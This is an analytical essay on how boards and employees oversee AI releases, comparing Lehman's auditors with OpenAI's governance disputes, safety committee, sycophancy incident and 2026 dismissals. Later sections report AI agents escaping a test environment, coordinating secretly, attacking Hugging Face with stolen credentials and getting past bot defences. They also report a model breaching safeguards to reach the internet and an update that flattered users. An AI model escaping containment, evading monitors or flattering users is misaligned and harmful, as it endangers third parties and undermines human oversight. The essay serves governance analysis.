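A company pays its own auditor. To keep executives from controlling the relationship, US law makes the board's audit committee responsible for choosing a listed company's auditor and setting its fees. Auditors still spend much of their time with the finance staff whose work they check. Ernst & Young addressed its 2007 engagement letter to O'Meara, then Lehman's chief financial officer, and when Lee made his allegation, its partners took the allegation to another Lehman executive. The examiner's account does not show that fees influenced the partners, but they deferred to management's answer, which is a reason to want an auditor who checks such answers independently.

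*The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy D* (Wiggins, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) explains that Ernst & Young, Lehman's auditor, was supposed to try to detect fraud. Auditing standards required it to report fraud by senior managers directly to the audit committee. It also had to discuss unusual transactions and the quality of Lehman's accounting with the committee, even where the accounting was acceptable. A separate federal law requires auditors to make sure the committee knows about likely illegal acts unless they are clearly trivial.

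Most of these duties depend on the auditor's judgment. A partner who already believes the accounting is proper may see no fraud to report and nothing unusual to discuss. Cruikshank's instruction was better in this respect because it covered every allegation, whether or not the auditor believed it. But the directors could not tell whether Ernst & Young had complied, because they did not know what Lee had said in the interview. They could have asked for Hansen's notes or spoken to Lee themselves. The board of an AI developer could similarly require the original text of employees' warnings and outside evaluators' results, as well as management's summary.

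## OpenAI's board and its release decisions, 2022 to 2025

In theory, OpenAI's directors were better placed than Lehman's to stop something dangerous. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that she believed this structure could resist investor pressure, but that it relied on executives to keep the board informed, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

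McCauley testified in *Musk v. OpenAI*, the source of much of the sworn evidence on what the directors knew. Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business. Few of the witnesses at the 2026 trial were neutral. Some had voted to remove Altman, another had founded a competing company, and Musk owned a rival AI developer. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

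### What the directors knew about three releases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Lopatto's live coverage of the trial in The Verge. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her account matches what Toner had already said publicly in 2024.

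Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied to Toner in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT had begun as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their point about the risk is fair. The launch is good evidence that executives could release a product without telling the board, but no known test result had warned against releasing it.

The other two disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body, separate from the board of directors, that reviewed new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the safety board had approved only one.

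Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, noted in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied the test and changed its account only after a former OpenAI employee reported it. According to TBPN Digest (2025), which also summarises Hagey, Altman and Brockman did not mention the breach during a six-hour board meeting, and one independent director heard about it in the hallway afterwards. The hallway story is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than Microsoft's admission that the test took place.

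Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the test in India carried little risk but set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The precedent matters because a company will be most tempted to skip a review when the model seems harmless, and staff who have skipped one without consequences will find it easier to skip the next. Microsoft ran the test, so OpenAI's executives may not have caused the breach, but they could have told the directors about it.

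The third dispute has the best evidence, because the main witness dealt with the problem herself. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. McCauley testified that the model was GPT-4 Turbo. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she then made sure the model went through the review. When asked whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati said no.

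Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made a stronger claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. He asked an expert on nonprofit governance, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. The expert said no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption. Whether Altman misstated the legal advice, and if so, whether he did it deliberately, remains in dispute.

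Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Altman told the jury he disagreed with witnesses who had described him as dishonest. A misunderstanding is possible, since advice about whether a rule applies can easily change as people repeat it. The company can guard against both errors and lies by requiring the lawyer or the review body to record its decision where anyone responsible for the release can read it. Toner and Murati each found a discrepancy by going to the original source, but a director who hears only that a model "has been approved" has no particular reason to do that.

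### Five days in November 2023

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before he confided in Toner. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Many of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever later testified that he did not know whether the directors had interviewed the other people he suggested.

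On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave no examples. Toner testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern that included "his resistance of board oversight".

The board did not dismiss Altman to stop a dangerous model. Toner said soon afterwards that the issue was trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated for the new board, had also found that product safety concerns were not behind the decision. Still, trust and safety are hard to separate, because directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them about an approval also have to doubt what he tells them about a model's risks.

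According to Lopatto, Altman testified that the directors would not elaborate on the charge that he lacked candour, and that he told them their plan to announce his firing in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it". He attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and did not concede that he had lied.

Within days, the board reversed its decision to fire Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated him. Toner said a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign immediately. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

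The board also lost the support of the people who had supplied its evidence. Murati, whom it had made interim chief executive, wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his firing. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". To keep the company from being destroyed, Sutskever signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return.

According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), one of Altman's conditions for coming back was that a "stable" board that "would work with me" replace the existing one. He returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth director who had voted against him, stayed.

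The directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, and no court or shareholder overturned their decision. But they could not make employees work for the person they chose, and Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. If nearly everyone had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but little of the company would have remained.

It is harder to say whether the directors would have succeeded if they had explained themselves. Murati's requests suggest that at least one senior executive might have been open to persuasion. The directors could have shown employees the documents on the GPT-4 enhancements, which would have been easier to check than a general charge about candour. But publishing the rest of their evidence could have exposed the colleagues who provided it. Staff also had reasons to want Altman back that no document would have changed,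 including the risk that the company would fail.

Dismissing the chief executive is also a poor way to control releases. A board that wants to hold back one model for a month does not usually want to replace the company's leader, and employees are less likely to revolt over a month's delay than over a dismissal. In 2023 the directors could not use this power, their most visible one, without putting the whole company at risk. In an article quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*, Toner and McCauley later concluded more broadly that self-governance mechanisms like OpenAI's "will not suffice".

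### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Directors depend less on executives for information if employees can write to them directly. Leopold Aschenbrenner tried this in 2023. He worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and he thought the company was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its models and research secrets.

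In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he first sent a memo on security to colleagues and some of the company's leaders. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to about two directors. By his account, the directors pressed executives about security, the executives were angry that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him an official warning.

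OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety measures, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He considered this normal practice at the time. He also said the company told him it had fired him rather than warning him again because of his security memo.

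OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. This conflicts with his timeline, which puts the incident after his memo, although the two sides may have meant different incidents.

The public evidence does not settle why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner. The months between the memo and the dismissal make simple retaliation somewhat less likely, but companies can also wait for a better pretext, as some of the drug-company employees found. OpenAI has not published the documents that would be most useful, the personnel warning and the record of the dismissal meeting. If the "contributing factor" test from Trevor Murray's case had applied, Aschenbrenner would have needed to show only that the memo played a part in his dismissal,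 not that the leak allegation was invented.

If his account is right, his warning reached the directors and they questioned executives about it, but he was not protected for having raised it. Other employees would have learned that warning the board was risky, whatever the company's official reason.

### A committee that can delay releases

In the spring of 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush new tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date, according to three anonymous people quoted in the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", but another representative acknowledged that it had compressed the safety review into one week and said this was not the best way to do it, as The Verge reported. The complaint was that testers had too little time, and there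 is no public sign that they found a danger that executives ignored.

Later that month, the board created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its four members were Taylor, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee was supposed to check.

In September 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, had joined in June. Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board oversee model launches and can delay one until the company has addressed their safety concerns. The committee also approves the company's criteria for a successful launch. It had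 reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model before the company published the update.

The new power is much easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman. Directors can object to a single release, and executives can end the dispute by fixing the problem. Kolter also brings technical knowledge. Campbell had worried that the directors who joined after the 2023 crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

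Access to information improved less. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, so the directors still hear about a model mainly from the people who want to release it. OpenAI also promised "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. This could give those teams real access to the board if the representatives can speak without executives present and are not chosen by them. OpenAI did not specify either point in its announcement.

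In late 2025, OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to restructure its business. Kolter said these agreements confirmed the committee's authority to delay or block releases, according to UNB. He declined to say whether the committee had ever used it. In the same interview, he described the power more mildly, saying "we can request delays".

A committee that has never delayed a release may still influence releases, because executives who expect an objection may fix the problem before the meeting. Or its members may simply accept what they are told. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how often the committee has asked for more tests or attached conditions to a launch, without naming the models.

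### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The most complete public account of a warning that failed to change an OpenAI release comes from the company itself. It concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when it should not. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI published it within ten days of launching the update, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

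During training, OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals and makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update then went through four kinds of checks:

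| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model feels to talk to | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users try the new version | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

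None of the checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but it had not made that research part of the launch process. The testers did not flag sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because of a few testers' subjective impressions. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

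The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow automated evaluations and A/B tests over the judgment of its testers. That is easier to see afterwards. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that odd behaviour is common in new models, that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong, and that a launch involves something like hundreds of signals. If OpenAI held back every update that felt strange to someone, it might release very few.

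OpenAI had a better reason to discount the A/B test, one it could have seen before the launch. The company had both trained and judged the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. If the training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the same flattery would have raised its ratings in the test. OpenAI therefore could not use good ratings to resolve the testers' concern, just as Merck could not use the comparison with naproxen to determine whether Vioxx was safe.

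OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days while the uneasy testers collected the answers that bothered them and someone wrote a test for the pattern. The previous version was working, so a short delay would have made little difference to users.

In its account, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on testers' judgments or indirect measurements, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. Previously, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) mostly to track progress and had not blocked launches directly because of them.

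These are real changes to the launch rules, and the commitment on testers' judgments addresses the decision that went wrong. However, that commitment does not specify how strong a tester's doubt must be, or who decides. OpenAI could set a sensible threshold by recording each tester's verdict before launch and comparing it with what users report afterwards. After a few dozen updates, it would know how often testers' feeling that something is off turns out to be right.

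OpenAI does not mention the Safety and Security Committee in its account of this update. It had described the committee's briefings as covering "major model releases", and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. One lesson it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but it did not extend the briefings to routine updates.

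## Employees' warnings and three dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

The testers who doubted the 2025 update to GPT-4o could not say exactly what was wrong with it. Two other OpenAI employees later made a more specific complaint, emailing top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published in The New York Times on September 29, made the emails public. The executives had replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards afterwards, according to Business Standard (2026), which reprinted the article.

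In July 2026, months after the emails, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The newspaper's headline described the warnings as ignored. Whether heeding them would have prevented the attack depends on what the employees asked for and how the agents escaped.

### The emails and OpenAI's reply

Staff had been raising similar concerns for months, according to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). Some had also asked whether the software OpenAI used for everyday security work had flaws. The two employees said the company either dismissed such questions or acted too slowly. Employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many daily security decisions, and that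 chief executive Sam Altman was not closely involved.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it was improving its practices as its models became more capable, recognised that it had to move faster, and had slowed some development. This general defence does not explain why executives thought the monitoring was good enough, or whether they had looked into the matter before they answered.

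Executives with authority over the tests rejected the warning in the emails rather than ignoring it, since they received it and replied. A rejection is justified only if its reasons fit the evidence. The public reply cited the release date, which is not evidence about the quality of monitoring and would have been the same whether the employees were right or wrong. The executives could have argued that existing checks would catch an escape, or that the models were too weak to attempt one, and perhaps they did so in messages that have not become public.

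OpenAI's reporting channels are mainly for breaches of its own rules, so they are little help to an employee who thinks the rules require too little monitoring. That employee has to persuade the executives who set the schedule or appeal to the board instead.

Outside researchers described similar treatment and gave their names. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI at first questioned its methods, and Stuckey disparaged the researchers in a shared Slack channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. By Wardle's account, his report waited in the official reporting programme until he contacted Stuckey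 and friends at the company, who responded promptly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500.

These cases concern ordinary software flaws, so they are weak evidence of how well OpenAI monitored its models, but they support the employees' complaint that warnings moved slowly. Wardle's experience suggests that the people who could fix the problem were willing to act once they heard about it. A better way of routing reports might have helped more than a change in leaders' attitudes.

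In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room. Some staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These recollections need some caution, because people remember warnings that came true more readily than those that did not. The emails are better evidence because they predate the attack.

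### Whether monitoring was the weakness that mattered

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers and look for information they needed for their task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to an independent report published in September, some of the agents also tried to send messages to Anthropic's Claude and used other AI models to get past a website's defences against bots.

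At least two protections failed. The test environment did not contain the agents, and nobody at OpenAI noticed in time to stop them. The emails reportedly concerned monitoring. Better monitoring would not have closed the hole the agents escaped through, but it could have alerted someone who could shut them down.

OpenAI has since produced evidence that this would have been possible. On October 29, it announced that it had replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Thirty hours is ample time to stop a test. However, OpenAI built these monitors after the attack, when its engineers knew what to look for. If the monitors had also flagged hundreds of harmless sessions a day, staff might not have reached the real alarm in time.

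Events in September suggest the weakness was real and outlasted the attack. OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards and reached the internet. When staff reviewed the records, they found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected, the kind of failure the two employees had described.

It is harder to show that acting on the emails would have prevented the attack. The details of the monitoring the employees requested are not public, and a system that only stored records for later study would not have stopped the attack. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed cases in which their models escaped from tests and attacked other computers, so such an incident might happen even at a company that had not rejected a similar warning. The fairest conclusion is that the employees correctly identified one of the weaknesses that mattered, and that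 fixing it would have given OpenAI a good chance of limiting the damage.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The allegation remains unproven. The emails could help the state if they become evidence, because they show that executives had been told about poor monitoring. OpenAI could answer that a warning about monitoring is not a prediction that agents would break into another company.

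A lawsuit like this makes it riskier for executives to reject a good warning, but also riskier to have one in writing, so a cautious company might encourage staff to raise concerns only by telephone. Spoken warnings can fail to reach the directors, as happened at Lehman with the allegation Matthew Lee made aloud. A company protects itself better by answering each written warning with written reasons. If the reasons were sensible at the time, they help the company in court even when the decision turns out badly.

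OpenAI was also slow to tell Congress about the warnings. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company about its security before the newspaper's report appeared. OpenAI's August 31 reply did not mention the emails, according to a later letter from Casar and 19 other House Democrats.

### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff in the week that the warnings became public. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. The New York Times did not name the two employees behind the emails, and no public evidence connects the dismissals to its article.

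Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had worked together on a paper about *chain-of-thought monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It often reveals what a model is planning, so people can read it to catch bad behaviour, as long as developers do not build models that reason in a form nobody can read. The three gave their side in an open letter dated October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They sent it to three oversight bodies: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

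Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that he was told the reason only orally, that it was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received no details of what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still working out its rules, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

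Mikita Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. His other work was on a set of commitments between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, which required him to talk to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said he was told on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denies.

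Jasmine Wang, who helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), said OpenAI's complaint against her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox with nothing to distinguish them from her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

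The letter also addresses two rumours. On September 1, the news site The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The three deny being the article's source and say it damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also say that colleagues had heard allegations about a shared memo meant for the board, and that OpenAI never raised these allegations with the three of them.

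### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's explanation has stayed broadly the same. On October 1, it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI wrote on October 9 that a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also gave reporters an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

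OpenAI has been less clear about whether the dismissals involved METR. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, without connecting the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. But it told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and, in NPR's paraphrase, that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. This wording implies that some of the alleged mishandling took place in that work. METR declined to comment on the firings.

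It emerged later in October that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt were set to disappear. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that had joined METR's investigation. Many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so the setting is poor evidence of a leak. OpenAI still had good reason to dislike it, because a company that has just had a serious incident can expect lawsuits and official inquiries and needs records of what its staff told outsiders. The setting also hurts the researchers, because the lost messages might have shown that they shared nothing confidential.

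Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three at about the same time, that two of them had investigated the company's most serious known incident, and that communicating with outside researchers was part of their work. Wang acknowledges that she opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the three wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time". A copy of the policy showing its date would do much to settle this.

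OpenAI has not disclosed what information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. Employers often keep such details private, partly to protect the people they dismiss, but that does not explain why the company would withhold the reasons from the researchers themselves. Korbak says he received nothing in writing, and Balesni has publicly invited OpenAI to send him its specific concerns.

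### Telling retaliation from ordinary discipline

Dismissing someone who has raised safety concerns is not always retaliation, since a conscientious critic can also break a reasonable rule. A company may also find a real breach but punish it more harshly because the employee had been a nuisance. Under the "contributing factor" test from Trevor Murray's case, an employee could still win if the company had mixed motives.

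The following evidence would help to distinguish the two explanations.

| Evidence | More likely under retaliation | More likely under ordinary discipline |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | OpenAI adopted or tightened it after the conduct | It was in force and plainly covered the conduct |
| The start of the investigation | It followed an objection by one of the three | It followed a leak or a security alert |
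| Colleagues who did the same | They kept their jobs | OpenAI dismissed them too, including those who had raised no concerns |
| The people who decided | Executives whose plans the three had opposed | Managers with no stake in those plans |
| The material shared | Only what the investigation or the cross-company work needed | Secrets that the recipients had no reason to see |

How OpenAI treated colleagues who broke the same rule may be the most useful evidence, because assessing it doesn't require knowing an executive's motives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 12 employees had broken the rule and four of them had pressed for more outside oversight. If OpenAI dismissed three of the 12, and all three came from those four, chance would produce that result less than 2% of the time, because only four of the 220 possible groups of three consist entirely of critics.

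That calculation assumes that OpenAI looked equally hard for breaches among all its staff. If it checked only the phones of people who had worked with METR, it would find disappearing messages only among them, however common the setting was elsewhere. The choice of whom to investigate therefore needs its own explanation, and there may be an innocent one. The Information's article was about monitoring models' reasoning, so anyone looking for its source would naturally start with the people who worked on that subject. OpenAI has not said whether its investigation began this way.

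Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because computer logs would show when she opened the message and whether she had opened others. Her requests to the IT department and her note to the executive should also have left records. If these records match her account, dismissal was a severe response to a mistake she reported herself, and hard to explain unless there was something else against her. If the logs show that she repeatedly read the executive's mail, OpenAI's account becomes much stronger, at least in her case.

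Casar and his colleagues asked for some of this evidence in their letter of October 29. They put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and requested answers by November 13. They asked what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and urged Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. OpenAI does not have to answer a letter from members of Congress, so documents are more likely to emerge from a lawsuit.

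The case resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024. He too had been in contact with directors and lost his job over an alleged leak to outside researchers. The resemblance suggests that, more than two years later, OpenAI had still not made clear what its researchers could send, and to whom. It does not prove that OpenAI uses leak rules against critics. Safety researchers consult outsiders more than most employees do, so they will break such rules more often even if the company enforces them fairly.

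### Whether the dismissals discouraged others

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak, and that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They are well placed to hear from people still at the company, but they also have a stake in the claim.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerates open criticism. According to the letter, 394 of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July petition for tools to slow AI development deliberately. The three dismissed employees wrote that until their last week they could raise concerns and disagree openly. This is compatible with the rejected emails, because employees can be free to speak and still have no influence. The evidence also suggests that any new fear will mostly affect contact with outsiders, since that was the stated complaint against two of the three.

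Staff may become more cautious even if they do not believe that OpenAI retaliated. A researcher who wants to ask METR about a strange test result can easily avoid repeating what Korbak did wrong if they know exactly what it was. If they do not know, the safest choice is not to call. Vague explanations for the dismissals can therefore discourage useful conversations even if all three were fair. OpenAI could reduce this effect without conceding anything about its motives. The letter asks it to set out how employees may work with outside organisations. A short written rule on what they may share, with a named person to approve and record exceptions, would protect both the company's secrets and the researcher.

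The loss could be large. In the invented example from the start, 20% of serious findings led to action. If fear halved the reporting rate, only 10% would lead to action, even if every later stage worked as before.

OpenAI has some of the data needed to measure the effect. It introduced its procedure for flagging incidents in September, shortly before the dismissals, so it could compare the number of reports before and after October 1. The total alone might mislead, because incidents and publicity about them also affect how much people report. The share of reports that employees sign would be a better measure of fear. If employees began to send anonymously the kinds of reports they used to sign, they had probably become more afraid.

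OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, including one to honour Altman's September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators. The researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to limit such work. In November, the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The restrictions are consistent with the researchers' fear, although a company might also limit outsiders' access for security reasons unrelated to the three.

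### Two resignations

Other employees resigned and made their concerns public. Constantin (2026) reported on October 3, in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had resigned and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and issued dire warnings about where the technology was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face attack contributed to Coxon's decision and that the resignation drew lawmakers' attention.

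Internal channels are poorly suited to concerns on this scale. The attack that troubled Coxon involved another company's agents, so nobody at Anthropic could have fixed what went wrong. Robinson's proposal would change how a whole industry operates, which a hotline or a safety committee cannot decide. Employees at US nuclear plants can take a concern to government inspectors who work on site, without first convincing managers, but the two people who wrote the OpenAI emails had no equivalent.

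Resigning also has a drawback for safety. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and no longer has to fear dismissal, but loses access to test results and any say over the next release. After the public hears one strong warning, the company has one fewer person who can give the next. The two employees who wrote about monitoring instead stayed and made a specific request to people who could have granted it. The public learned of the request only after the attack.

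## Releases that OpenAI and Anthropic held back or restricted

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's executives told two worried employees that tests had to move as quickly as possible. After the attack, the company paused some of its research for weeks while it improved its monitoring. By October 2026, it had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and it offers the less restricted version of its strongest model only to organisations it approves.

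### How OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

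Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as a hardened browser opened a file. OpenAI rated the model Critical on September 1.

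| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
| Not public | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| August 7 | Paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run it had held back |
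| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

The two-week training pause seems to have come from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI wrote that it paused after the incident to secure its training systems, but did not tell reporters when the pause began, according to Shepp News. The attack was public by then, so outside pressure could explain the pause just as well as the staff's own judgment. Astra's test results explain the work OpenAI stopped on August 7 and the slower release. Astra took no part in the attack, and outsiders learned of its results only when OpenAI published them, so Astra is the clearer case of a finding that changed a decision.

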